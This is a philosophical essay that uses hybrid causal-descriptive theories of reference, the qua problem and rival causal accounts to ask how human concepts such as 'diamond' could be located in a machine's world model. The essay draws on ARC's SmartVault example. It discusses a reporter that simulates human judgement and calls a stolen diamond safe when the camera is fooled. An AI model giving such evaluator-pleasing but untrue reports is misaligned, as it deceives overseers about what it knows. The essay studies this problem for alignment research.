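# Hybrid causal-descriptive theories of reference as a standard for locating human concepts in a machine's world model

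## Why would anyone need a theory of reference to question an AI model?

Reference is the relation between a word and what it picks out, called its referent. "Aristotle" picks out one particular Greek, and "gold" picks out a metal, including any still in the ground. A theory of reference explains what makes this so. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny hold a hybrid theory, on which people attach a word to its referent through both causal contact with the thing, or with samples of it, and a general description under which they think of it, such as "animal" or "material object". The theory belongs to a debate about human language that took its present shape in the 1970s. It may also be useful in artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers want to question capable models in ordinary words, and an ordinary word may have no obvious counterpart in a model's world model, the internal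 representation it uses to predict what will happen.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful machine-learning systems do what people intend, built its first technical report around an example of this. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. An AI system operates the building's sensors and actuators to keep thieves out. The system relies on a predictor, a network trained to take in video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predict what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos that model scores highly.

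Some actions look good on camera but are disastrous. They might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the diamond is gone. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor has to take account of the theft somewhere in its computation. So the machine already contains the information the owner wants, which is whether the diamond is still there. To let the owner ask for it, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers human questions. People can train the reporter only on scenes they can judge, so they label scenes simple enough that anyone who watches the video can be sure what happened, and they hope that honest answers carry over to harder scenes.

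The hope may fail. Suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the values the predictor has inferred for its own variables into values for the human's variables, and answers from those. Another, the human simulator, uses only the predicted video and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude. On correctly labelled scenes the two give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes. The two reporters' answers differ only when a theft fools the camera, in which case the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

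*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a version of this. It considers training strategies that reward answers according to an evaluator's best guess, where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. If such a strategy is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training, it may output one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem shows only that this may happen, and it does not rule out strategies that look inside the model and so are not indifferent, but those strategies need to know what to look for.

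### What "diamond" would have to match

A direct translator needs a way to translate the predictor's variables into the human's. In the easy case that Christiano and colleagues describe, the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what occupies it. The translator can search the points for the diamond and check which of the human's locations includes that point. This works because "diamond" is one of the values that the predictor's variables can take.

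A machine may not represent the world using human concepts. A person's ontology, the objects, kinds and properties they use to represent the world, contains diamonds and robbers. A machine's might contain atoms, fields, or regularities for which people have no word. An ontology mismatch occurs when the machine has no variable that plainly corresponds to the human concept. Christiano and colleagues think that a clean mismatch of physical levels is a useful picture but unlikely in practice. They worry more about messy cases, in which a network does part of its thinking in ways that no one would recognise as abstractions. In its announcement of the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

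Suppose that the predictor has one variable for a lattice of carbon atoms on the pedestal, another for a hard transparent object of a certain weight, and a third for whatever sends a certain pattern of light to the lens. The three variables agree in every scene that people can label with confidence, but they would no longer all agree if a good fake diamond were on the pedestal. Because the labels cover only scenes in which the variables agree, people cannot use them to tell which variable the owner was asking about.

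A precise chemical definition does not remove the difficulty. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, uses diamond as its example because it looks easy to define as carbon atoms, each covalently bound to four others. A programmer who knows this definition may still not know where the machine represents carbon, or what carbon is ultimately made of. And once the machine's ontology includes neutrons, someone has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon for this purpose.

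A penalty on complexity may not select a reporter that translates the machine's model rather than simulating a human. The penalty ought to favour translation, because a human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, whereas a translator needs only a function for each human concept. But Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which the translating functions grow longer as more layers separate the human's rigid bodies from the machine's physics, until simulating the human is simpler. They grant that the example is unrealistic and cannot scale forever. Even where the penalty does favour translation, it favours the shortest one, which need not be about diamonds.

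Another suggestion, relying on the model's command of English, does not separate honest answers from merely plausible ones. Christiano and colleagues accept that a model understands the word "diamond" if it can predict how people would answer any question about diamonds, but a human simulator uses the same ability. They suspect that people who studied the machine's world model for long enough would recognise the true correspondence, and that their understanding might "click into place". They still want a description of how people would recognise that a correspondence is correct, for any Bayes net.

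Even the definition of honesty depends on this. For Friedl and colleagues, an agent that answers *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest when *y* is the most probable value of *Y* by the agent's own lights:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | what the agent observes), for every possible value *y′*

where Pr is probability in the agent's subjective model. The formula has no meaning unless *Y* is a variable in that model. Friedl and colleagues secure this by assumption: the agent's model and the true model of the environment share the same variables, and each question names one of them unambiguously. They list both assumptions among the paper's limitations, and ask what an honest answer would even be when the variable in question maps to nothing in the agent's world model.

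There is some reason to think the mismatch will often be mild. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. They show that the first agent's variable must be a function of the second's if the observables are independent of one another given the first variable's value, and each observable alone is enough to determine that value. Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the chunks give no further information about each other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, this is guaranteed for no other hidden variables. If "diamond" expresses a concept like temperature, then the machine's variables determine whether a diamond is present,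 however strange those variables are. But the guarantee covers only observables on which the two agents' predictions agree, and the vault is worrying because the predictor can predict things that the owner cannot. Someone also still has to establish which hidden variable the word "diamond" expresses, which is a question about reference.

### Descriptions and causes

Philosophers have given two classical answers to the question of what a word refers to. Descriptivism, which descends from Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. "Socrates" refers to the Greek philosopher who drank hemlock, if that is how the speaker thinks of him. The view matches how people clear up confusion about names. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), a speaker mentions Boris to a listener who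 knows two people of that name, then clarifies with the description "the former Prime Minister". Later versions of descriptivism replace the single description with a cluster. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, compares this to a weighted vote among the speaker's beliefs about the thing. The name refers to whatever satisfies most of them by weight, and to nothing if no single thing wins.

An engineer might also try descriptivism in the vault case, by collecting what people believe about diamonds and looking for the variable that best fits those beliefs. Kripke's two objections to descriptivism are therefore worth explaining in detail.

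Kripke's argument from ignorance is that people can refer to someone without knowing enough to identify him. A man in the street who is asked about Richard Feynman may say only that Feynman is "a physicist or something." That description fits many people, but when the man wonders aloud who Feynman is, he is still wondering about Feynman.

The argument from error concerns people whose identifying description is false. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If descriptivism were true, these people would be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they would still be referring to Gödel. He also considers the reply that "Gödel" means the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof, but finds it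 circular. People can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so the attribution cannot be what makes the reference possible.

The Schmidt case rests on a judgement about an imaginary story, and some descriptivists still defend their view. Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* surveys their newer proposals, including descriptions that mention causes or the name itself. Kripke allows that a description sometimes fixes a reference, as when astronomers named Neptune as the cause of irregularities in other planets' orbits before anyone had seen it, but he claims that most reference does not work this way.

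The argument from ignorance extends to kind terms, general words such as "water", "tiger" and "diamond" that apply to every member of a kind. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. In 1750, speakers on the two planets would have described what they called "water" in the same way, and nobody could have told the liquids apart. Putnam judged that the word still referred to a different liquid on each planet. This case is more relevant to the vault, because a perfect fake would match the description of a diamond without being one, just as Twin Earth's liquid matches the description of water.

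In Kripke's alternative, which he called a better picture rather than a theory, reference begins with a baptism, when someone in the presence of a thing gives it a name. Devitt calls the attachment of a word to a thing through perceptual contact *grounding*. Everyone else acquires the word by reference borrowing. Parents name a baby, their friends learn the name from them, and others learn it from the friends. Eventually a stranger who could not pick the person out of a crowd can use the name to refer to that person. When borrowers learn the name, they must intend to use it for the same thing as the lender. In Kripke's example, a man who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Reference depends on the actual chain, so borrowers can forget where they got a word or even be wrong about it.

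Devitt sets out the version for kinds in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reference* (1998). People ground "gold" in samples, and the word then refers to everything with the same sort of internal structure. For gold, that means everything with atomic number 79, whether or not anyone knows about atomic numbers. Devitt adds that speakers typically ground a word many times, and he uses this to account for mistakes and shifts in reference.

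This does not mean that a word refers to whatever caused the speaker to utter it. Raatikainen warns against this misreading: a friend's question may cause someone to say "Aristotle", but the name does not refer to the question. In the vault, the misreading would imply that a labeller who says "yes, it's there" is talking about an image on a screen, because the image is the direct cause of the answer.

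Contact with a sample doesn't by itself settle which kind a word refers to, because any sample belongs to many kinds at once. This is called the qua problem. The stone on the pedestal is a diamond, a gem, a piece of carbon and a transparent solid. According to Raatikainen, Devitt and Sterelny concluded that whoever introduces a name must think of its bearer under some general category, called a sortal, and that their causal theory had to become a "descriptive-causal" one. Raatikainen thinks this concession leaves the causal theory essentially intact, because a sortal is much too unspecific to determine a referent alone.

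### What a standard has to do

A theory of reference connects words to things. Applying one to the vault takes a further step, from the thing that "diamond" refers to, to the variable by which the machine represents that thing. A standard that covers both steps must meet three requirements. First, it must select one variable, or a definite function of several, because if it is unsettled whether a reporter tracks the carbon lattice or the pattern of light, its answer is unsettled when the two disagree. Second, that variable or function must be the one the owner's question is about, even when the owner would be fooled. Third, the standard must keep selecting correctly in situations that nobody has labelled, because those are the only situations in which the owner needs to ask.

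Kripke's objections show where descriptivism would fall short. A description as thin as most people's description of Feynman would fit several variables and select none of them. A false description would select the wrong variable, just as descriptivism implies that everyone in the Schmidt story is talking about Schmidt. A competent thief would try to produce exactly such false beliefs. The causal picture does better on unlabelled situations, at least in theory, because a word grounded in a few samples already applies to every further instance of the kind, including those that no speaker will ever examine. But it has trouble selecting one kind from the many that the samples share, and the hybrid theory uses the sortal to do this.

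Whether the hybrid theory can serve as the standard depends on two questions. The first is whether causal contact and a sortal together narrow the candidates to one variable or leave several. The second arises because a sortal is a belief about what sort of thing is being named, and such beliefs are sometimes false. We need to know what a word refers to when the people who introduced it were wrong about this.

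## What is the qua problem, and how does the hybrid theory answer it?

In the second edition of their textbook, *Language and Reality* (1999), Devitt and Sterelny illustrate the qua problem with an echidna, a spiny animal from Australia and New Guinea that lays eggs. A word that someone grounds in an echidna should apply to whatever shares its underlying nature. "But which underlying nature?" they ask. "The sample shares many" (quoted in Reinikainen 2024, *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*). The animal shares one nature with other echidnas, another with all monotremes, the few mammals that lay eggs, and others with all mammals and all vertebrates.

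The answer affects what the new word applies to. If the speaker named the animal as an echidna, the word applies only to echidnas. If the speaker named it as a monotreme, the word also applies to the platypus, and if as a vertebrate, to herrings and people. The speaker could have made the same gesture and the same sound in front of the same animal in every case. Philosophers use the Latin word *qua*, "in the capacity of", to mark the difference between naming a thing as one kind and as another. Sterelny gave the qua problem its name in *Natural Kind Terms* (1983).

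### What a pointing finger leaves open

Sterelny's problem is wider than the echidna example suggests. According to *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic 2024), Sterelny raised it at three points in naming. Suppose a person points at a cat and utters a new word. Nothing seems to determine whether the word names an individual or a property of that individual, such as being a cat. If it names an individual, nothing seems to determine which one. If it names a property, nothing seems to determine which one, because the speaker is in causal contact with many properties at once.

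The question "Which individual?" arises even when there is only one cat in the room. Jutronić (2019) discusses Devitt's favourite example, his cat Nana, in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*. Someone who sees only Nana's head for a few seconds, as she peers around a corner, has had perceptual contact with part of a cat and with a short stretch of its life, which philosophers call a time-slice. Yet "Nana" names the whole animal throughout its life. Papic adds the cat minus its hair as another candidate for what the name refers to, one much harder to tell from the whole cat. In Reinikainen's example, people named the whole Moon, although for most of history they could see only one side of it.

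An animal also belongs to kinds outside zoology. A horse, for example, may be a pet as well as a mammal. The kinds to exclude can be narrower than the intended one as well as wider, since a tiger may be a Siberian tiger. In her doctoral thesis, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic says that a purely causal theory would have to explain how contact with one tiger makes "tiger" a kind term rather than that animal's proper name, and then how the contact selects a single appropriate kind. For proper names, the theory would have to explain how contact with an animal makes a word its name rather than a kind term.

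Devitt and Sterelny accept that "echidna" refers to echidnas. Their point, as Reinikainen reports it, is that a speaker could have named one of the other things instead. English has words for parts of an animal ("paw"), stages of its life ("kitten") and the wider groups it belongs to ("mammal"). Two people could stand in the same place, look at the same cat, and introduce words with different referents. If their causal contact is the same, something else has to account for the difference. Richard Miller and Max Deutsch reply that the contact itself singles out one property, but Devitt and Sterelny look for the difference in the speaker's mind.

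Peter Geach was their forerunner. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke attributes to him the view that anyone who names a thing by pointing must apply a sortal. The speaker would have to say something like "I use 'Nixon' as a name of that man", so that nobody thinks the speaker is pointing at his nose. Papic notes that Kripke dismissed the worry.

### Thinking of it as an animal

Devitt and Sterelny also answer the problem with a sortal. In a sentence that Jutronić quotes, they require only that the grounder think of the cause of the experience under the sortal "at some level". The thought may be explicit, or the grounder may be unaware of it. Someone who sees Nana's head come round the corner and thinks of what she sees as an animal has excluded the head, because a head is not an animal. She has also excluded the time-slice, because an animal lasts longer than a few seconds.

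Reinikainen finds that all the main hybrid theories start from two conditions. The description must be true of the thing or kind that the speaker names. It must also be non-trivial, meaning that it rules out some other description, and the more it rules out, the less trivial it is. It does not have to fit only one thing in the world because, as Papic explains, causal contact also helps determine what the speaker refers to.

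Set notation makes the division of labour exact. Let *S* contain everything that the speaker is in contact with and could be naming: the cat, its head, its present time-slice, its colour, the species, the wider groups. Let *D* contain everything anywhere that fits the description. Then:

referent = the only member of *S* ∩ *D*

Contact alone leaves every candidate in *S*, and a description alone leaves every candidate in *D*. The description "animal", for example, fits every animal. But *S* and *D* may have only one member in common, and then the word refers to that member. If they have none in common, the speaker has named nothing. If they have several, it is indeterminate which one the word refers to.

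This let Devitt and Sterelny bring back a description without returning to descriptivism. "That man" may be enough to identify Feynman for someone who is looking at him, but not for someone who has only heard of him. In the first edition of their book (1987), quoted in Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science* (2007), they add that their change affects only grounding, so people who borrow a word need not associate the correct category with it. A child who comes across the word "echidna" in a story and concludes that echidnas are a kind of cactus still refers to echidnas, provided that the chain leads back to speakers who met one and thought of it as an animal.

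Fernández Moreno (2016) disagrees about borrowing, arguing in *The Reference of Natural Kind Terms* that the theory of borrowing should be descriptive-causal too, and that descriptive elements also enter into what counts as being of the same kind. Putnam had conceded something similar about sameness of kind. According to Reinikainen, he thought that speakers' interests or the context help settle whether two samples count as the same liquid. On borrowing, Devitt and Sterelny seem to have the better position, because Kripke's cases of ignorance and error are all cases of borrowing. A hybrid theory that required every borrower to have the correct category would lose some of the causal picture's appeal.

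### How much the category has to exclude

Reinikainen compares several descriptions that a person naming tigers might have in mind. "That thing" rules out nothing, so *S* stays the same size. "That material thing" rules out little more, since the tiger's stripes and shape remain candidates. "That animal species" rules out the stripes and shape, any single tiger or part of a tiger, and wider groups such as felines and mammals, because none of these is a species.

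The word "species" does most to settle which kind the term refers to. Devitt and Sterelny's example categories, "animal" and "material object", are better suited to names. Even then, they don't fully settle what a name refers to, because the cat minus its hair would presumably still be an animal. For a kind term, "animal" doesn't solve the original problem, because echidnas, monotremes, mammals and vertebrates are all kinds of animal. The speaker also needs some idea of the level at which the word is to apply.

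The biologist's idea of a level gives the wrong answer in the echidna example. Zoologists recognise four living species of echidna, so a speaker who looked at a short-beaked echidna and thought "that animal species" would have named only the short-beaked ones. Perhaps speakers have something looser in mind, like a sort of animal that one can tell from others at a glance. That would probably give the right result for "echidna", but it requires much more of the speaker than thinking that the thing is an animal.

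A more specific category is more likely to be wrong. "Thing" is true of everything, but "animal" is not, and "animal species" can be false in all the same ways and a few more. The description has to exclude a lot to solve the qua problem, but each further exclusion can also rule out what the speaker was pointing at. Devitt and Sterelny had reservations themselves, particularly about kind terms, and Devitt later wondered whether the whole problem belonged to psychology rather than philosophy.

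### More than one sample

Devitt points out that speakers ground a word many times, which he calls multiple grounding. This makes the theory more realistic, since few words began with a ceremony. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, suggests reading "baptism" as a metaphor for whatever development brings a word into a particular use. Multiple grounding also makes the theory more tolerant of mistakes. Kripke remarked that the original sample of gold might have contained a little fool's gold. If speakers have grounded "gold" in real gold thousands of times, a few lumps of fool's gold need not affect what the word refers to.

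Further samples solve part of the qua problem, because they rule out kinds that are too narrow to include them all, but they never rule out a kind that is too wide. Once people have applied "echidna" to a second animal, it can hardly be the proper name of the first, and it can't refer to the first one's torn ear. If they have applied it to both short-beaked and long-beaked animals, it does not refer to one species only. But no number of echidnas will show that "echidna" doesn't mean "monotreme", "mammal" or "vertebrate", since every echidna is all three.

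To exclude wider kinds, such as monotremes or mammals, speakers need either a description that sets how general the kind is, as in Devitt and Sterelny's answer, or some things that they refuse to apply the word to. If a person calls one animal an echidna and says that a platypus isn't one, that is evidence that "echidna" doesn't refer to all monotremes. Pointing to more echidnas couldn't provide this evidence, because every echidna is also a monotreme.

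### When a speaker has named nothing

The hybrid theory is also meant to explain why some words refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, but which does not exist. Still, the people who introduced the word were in causal contact with something that produced the effects they wanted to explain, and oxygen was present when things burned. Raatikainen describes how philosophers of science have used this case against the causal theory. If a word refers to whatever its introducers were in contact with, then "phlogiston" ought to refer to oxygen.

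Devitt and Sterelny answer that grounding fails when the associated description is false of the thing or kind the speaker is trying to name. Burning things combine with oxygen rather than give it off. So if the chemists thought of phlogiston as a substance that burning things give off, nothing they were in contact with fits the description, and *S* ∩ *D* is empty.

Raatikainen doubts that the phlogiston example is a problem for causal theorists. They proposed the theory mainly for ordinary names and observable kinds such as water and tigers, and nobody introduced "phlogiston" while perceiving a sample of it. He compares the word to "Jack the Ripper", which Kripke himself took to mean roughly whoever committed the murders, or most of them. If we found that a different person had committed each murder, we could conclude that Jack the Ripper did not exist. A causal theorist can treat "phlogiston"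 the same way, as standing for a description, and keep the causal account for "water".

That reply seems right about phlogiston. It is less convincing about "witch", which Reinikainen mentions as an arguable case of a word that is empty without being theoretical. Accusers were often looking at the person they called a witch. If perceptual contact were enough for grounding, "witch" should refer to something, and it is hard to say what. A hybrid theorist can say that the accusers thought of these people as having magical powers, that none of them had any, and that the word therefore never acquired a referent. "Witch" supports requiring a true description better than "phlogiston" does.

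The same rule has a drawback. If the things we call cats turned out to be demons, a hybrid theorist whose description was "that animal species" would have to conclude that there are no cats. Kripke was inclined to say instead that cats had turned out not to be animals.

### Recognising the kind, or intending it

According to Jutronić, Sterelny's first solution, from 1983, had two requirements instead of a sortal. The grounder must assign causal powers to the kind, for instance by thinking of cats as things that catch mice or eat cockroaches. Cats have these powers because of a structure they share, so a person who has the powers in mind is connected to the structure without knowing what it is. The grounder must also have, or acquire, the ability to tell members of the kind from other things reasonably reliably. Sterelny thought of this as a perceptual skill, similar to recognising shapes.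 He held that it depends partly on how a person is embedded in her surroundings, so one could not identify it by examining her psychology alone.

An advantage of this version is that the speaker can be wrong about what sort of thing a cat is, since cats would still catch mice even if they turned out to be demons. But it may not solve the qua problem. Miller objected that someone who can pick out kangaroos can also pick out speedy herbivores, hopping marsupials, tourist attractions and food sources, so the ability does not settle which of these the new word refers to. Jutronić points out that Miller ignores the requirement about causal powers, but she thinks the requirement does not help, because an animal in front of the speaker has powers as a cat and powers as an animal, and the speaker would already have to have decided which powers to think about.

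The recognition requirement has a further problem. Miller builds a similar ability into his own theory, and Jutronić replies that people can ground a word without being able to tell the kind apart from others. Her reply applies equally to Sterelny. Someone who can't tell gold from pyrite can still point at a gold nugget and give the metal a name. Sterelny's "reasonably reliably" allows for some mistakes but doesn't specify how many.

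Amie Thomasson (2007) stays closer to Devitt and Sterelny. She holds that the speaker contributes conditions of application, which settle what sort of thing a name applies to. Jutronić explains this with "Hokusai", the name of the Japanese artist, an example taken from a discussion by Andrea Sauchelli. The people who named him implicitly intended the name for a human being, so it successfully refers to one. This intention plays the same role as the thought that Nana is an animal, but it is about how to use the name. Jutronić objects that Thomasson leaves the content of the implicit intention unspecified, which brings back the qua problem. The objection is partly fair. If the intention was to name a human being, it does exclude Hokusai's nose and the first five minutes of his life, but Thomasson's account doesn't explain how an intention that nobody expressed came to be about human beings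 in particular.

### Samples, foils and a conjecture

In a 2000 paper, Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher replaced the single category with a list of observed properties and a guess about what causes them. On their definition, which Schloeder quotes in full, a kind term comes with a range of samples, a range of foils that speakers contrast with the samples, and a list of properties φ₁, φ₂, … φₙ that ordinary members of the community can use. Every sample has all of the listed properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The term refers to the things that have a certain inner constitution, which must be a common constituent in the total causes of each listed property in each sample and must be absent from all the foils.

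The "total cause" of a property is everything that contributes to its presence. For a sample *s* and a property φᵢ, let *T*(*s*, φᵢ) be the set of contributing factors. The definition then amounts to this:

*K* = the factors that belong to *T*(*s*, φᵢ) for every sample *s* and every property φᵢ, minus any that are also in a foil

The term refers to everything with the inner constitution *K*. Speakers do not need to know what *K* is, but they conjecture that it exists. If they are wrong, the term fails to refer, although people may keep using it for a while. For "gold", as Schloeder explains, the listed properties might be malleability and ductility, and *K* is having atomic number 79.

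A complete example, "water", makes the procedure easier to judge. The samples, foils and properties in it are illustrative and do not come from Stanford and Kitcher.

1. People who know no chemistry take samples from a river, a well and a barrel of rain.
2. They list what they have noticed. The stuff is liquid on a mild day, it freezes in a hard frost, it boils away over a fire, and it dissolves salt.
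3. They choose olive oil and mercury as foils. Neither dissolves salt, so each lacks at least one of the listed properties.
4. Each sample has each property for a reason, whether or not anyone knows it. The river water freezes partly because of the cold, and partly because its molecules, each with two hydrogen atoms bonded to one oxygen atom, attract one another strongly enough to lock into a lattice. It dissolves salt partly because of the structure of salt, and partly because those same molecules carry an uneven electric charge and pull the salt apart.
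5. The factors that are not common to all these causes drop out. The cold contributes to freezing but not to boiling. The minerals in the river are missing from the rain. What the causes have in common inside the samples is the molecule H₂O, along with its ingredients: hydrogen, oxygen and electrons.
6. The foils remove the ingredients. Oil contains hydrogen and oxygen, and mercury contains electrons. The molecular structure H₂O is left.

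Most causal theorists would want this result. Ice and steam count as water although neither is liquid, and Twin Earth's liquid does not count as water although it has every property on the list. So the list does not define the word, and speakers use it only to identify the underlying nature of the samples.

Stanford and Kitcher's version also addresses which level of kind a term refers to, without requiring the speaker to have the concept of a species. If the foils for "echidna" include a platypus, they rule out any nature that echidnas share with all monotremes, which would be too broad, and if the samples come from several species of echidna, they rule out any nature peculiar to one species, which would be too narrow.

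Read literally, though, the definition can fail when a sample or foil is impure. Suppose the speakers had chosen gin as a foil because it stays liquid in a hard frost. Gin is more than half water, so the procedure would rule out H₂O, the right answer. Even olive oil holds a trace of water. Similarly, if one barrel among the samples had contained Twin Earth's liquid, there might have been no constitution common to every sample, and "water" would refer to nothing. Devitt's multiple grounding would let the thousands of other samples outweigh that barrel. Presumably Stanford and Kitcher's definition could also allow for impurities, for instance by requiring only that most samples have the constitution, but it would then need to specify how many are enough.

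Heavy water raises a different question. Its hydrogen atoms each contain a neutron, which ordinary hydrogen atoms lack, and it freezes at nearly 4 °C instead of 0 °C. Was the constitution behind the original samples "hydrogen and oxygen, two to one", or "*ordinary* hydrogen and oxygen, two to one"? Both descriptions fit nearly all the molecules in every sample, and neither fits the molecules of oil or mercury. Schloeder argues from the discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons, that a word's existing meaning can leave such a question open. If so, Stanford and Kitcher's procedure would have no right answer to find. A defender could settle the matter by adding a foil or two, but only after someone had thought of the question.

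In this version the speaker still contributes a description that has to be true, which is why Reinikainen classes it as a hybrid theory. The samples must have the listed properties, and there must be a common cause. But he also thinks the causal structure can select the kind without the speaker's help. The molecular structure of water explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves things as it does, and it would do so even if nobody had listed those properties or conjectured a common cause. If he is right, a person who points at a river and thinks only "that kind of thing" may already have named water.

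## Can causation do the work without a description?

A pure causal theory holds that causal contact alone can fix the reference of at least some words. Its defenders accept that people sometimes introduce a word by description, as astronomers did with "Neptune", but they deny that people always need a description. If they are right, someone can name echidnas without thinking of them as animals, or as anything else. The sortal that the hybrid theory requires, such as "animal", is then unnecessary, and reference doesn't depend on whether it is true of echidnas.

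Some history seems to support them. Medieval European natural scientists were badly mistaken about the nature of magnets. Richard Miller, whom Reinikainen quotes, asks how they could have been mistaken about magnets unless they were referring to magnets. Deutsch (2021), in *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference Grounding?*, generalises the point. He takes Kripke's arguments from ignorance and error to suggest that many of our words acquired their referents through causation alone, and he calls the qua problem an illusion. The magnet example doesn't prove this, because a hybrid theorist can reply that the scientists were right about something, since they presumably thought of a magnet as a kind of stone that attracts iron.

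Reinikainen also limits the claim to kinds that people can observe, such as elephants, gold and water, and does not extend it to electrons. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the usual objection to extending it further, which is that a word for an unobservable kind could hardly fail to refer if it referred to whatever causes certain effects. The claim covers "diamond", since people can observe diamonds, but an owner who wanted to ask a machine whether a virus was in the ventilation system would probably need a description.

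### Learning to tell kangaroos apart

Miller's own theory dates from 1992. In the formulation that Jutronić gives, a speaker S who is in perceptual contact with a thing x can ground a word in a kind Q if:

x, as a Q, causes S to acquire a reliable ability to discriminate Qs

Suppose someone meets a kangaroo, learns a word for it, and can then tell kangaroos from other things. The animal was also a marsupial, a source of food and a tourist attraction. But the meeting has not taught her to pick out marsupials or tourist attractions, so her word refers to kangaroos, not to any of these. She need not know which of the animal's features gave her the ability to recognise kangaroos. Miller points out that children who know fewer than a hundred words learn to react differently to dogs and cats, and he regards the descriptions people come up with as mere by-products.

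The account depends mostly on the words "as a Q", which Miller explains by asking what would have happened if the animal had been different. The speaker has named marsupials only if the animal would have taught her to recognise marsupials had it been a marsupial but not a kangaroo. Presumably it would not, since a wombat would have taught her to recognise wombats. She has named kangaroos only if the animal would have taught her to recognise kangaroos had it been a kangaroo but not a marsupial. This is harder to assess, because if the same ancestry makes an animal both a kangaroo and a marsupial, no animal could be a kangaroo without being a marsupial.

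Jutronić objects that the speaker faces a kangaroo and a marsupial at the same time, so she must still think of the animal as one or the other. Miller can reply that the speaker does not choose which ability to acquire. Jutronić's stronger objection is that he takes the ability for granted, without explaining why a person who has met one kangaroo can then recognise kangaroos, rather than marsupials or large brown things. The reason is probably that human perception sorts animals by overall shape. If so, the explanation depends on human psychology, and a machine's variables need not sort animals the same way.

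In her thesis, Papic compares Miller's theory with an earlier one by Penelope Maddy, who proposed in 1984 that a speaker's brain determines what she has named. Contact with gold stimulates one set of nerve cells and contact with yellow things another, so there is a fact about which of the two the speaker has perceived. But a horse in complete darkness stimulates nothing, and a distant cow may stimulate the cells for horses. Maddy therefore treated the cells as fallible detectors of whichever kind figures in the best scientific explanation of how they respond. Papic thinks that this yields a definite referent if one grants the assumptions about nature and the brain, but that it then becomes hard to explain how anyone names anything except the most natural kind in view.

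She also raises the distality problem. A gold nugget causes the nerve cells to respond, but so do the light it reflects, the image on the retina and the signals in the optic nerve. Maddy's theory does not determine which of these the speaker has named.

Both difficulties matter in the vault. The people who label the scenes can tell a diamond from an empty pedestal, but not from a good fake. So the kind they can reliably discriminate is closer to "things that look like a diamond on camera", which the machine represents as the pattern of light reaching the lens. A reporter that used this variable would call the diamond safe whenever a person watching would think so, which is how the human simulator answers. An engineer could weaken "reliable" to mean reliable in surroundings where good fakes are rare. The carbon lattice would then qualify, but so would the pattern of light, because anyone who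 can recognise one there can recognise the other.

### Hot acid and elephants

Deutsch thinks that a more general fact about causes is enough. As Papic reports his argument, when hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the liquid's heat causes the break, not its acidity, and nobody finds this mysterious. Now suppose that Adam meets a large, strange creature in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". The creature is an elephant, but it is also a mammal, grey and loud. For Deutsch, its being an elephant causes Adam to speak, much as the heat causes the glass to break, and so "elephant" refers to elephants. Adam must want to name something, but he needs no particular idea of what he is naming. He also doesn't have to learn to recognise elephants, so the problem of distant cows does not arise.

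In her 2024 reply, Papic says that Deutsch owes an account of what separates the properties that matter to an effect from those that don't. She supplies one from the philosophers he cites. Let *c* be a cause, *e* its effect, and *F* and *G* properties that they have:

- *F* is causally relevant if *c*, which is *F*, causes *e*, which is *G*, and *e* would not have been *G* if *c* had not been *F*.
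- *F* is causally irrelevant if *c*, which is *F*, causes *e*, which is *G*, and *e* would still have been *G* if *c* had not been *F*.

The test gives the right result for the beaker, since a cold liquid would not have broken it and a hot liquid without acid would have. It also seems to give the result Deutsch wants for Adam, who would still have spoken if the elephant had been quiet, but not if the creature had been something other than an elephant.

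But Papic points out that the thickness of the glass, the shape of the beaker and the pressure in the room are relevant as well as the heat, so they pass the test too. This creates no indeterminacy for beakers, because an effect can depend on many properties at once, as a basketball's bounce depends on both its shape and its density. A kind term, however, has to refer to one kind, and if several properties are relevant to what Adam says, the test leaves several candidates. Deutsch therefore needs every property except one to be irrelevant, and his analogy gives no reason to expect this.

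Papic then shows that many properties pass in Adam's case. Adam would not have spoken if he had not perceived the elephant, so his perceiving it passes. Papic thinks that counting only properties of the sample would assume a solution to a large part of the qua problem, because a causal theorist still has to explain what makes that elephant the sample. Even with that restriction, the elephant's location and size pass, because Adam would have said nothing if it had been on the other side of the globe or microscopic.

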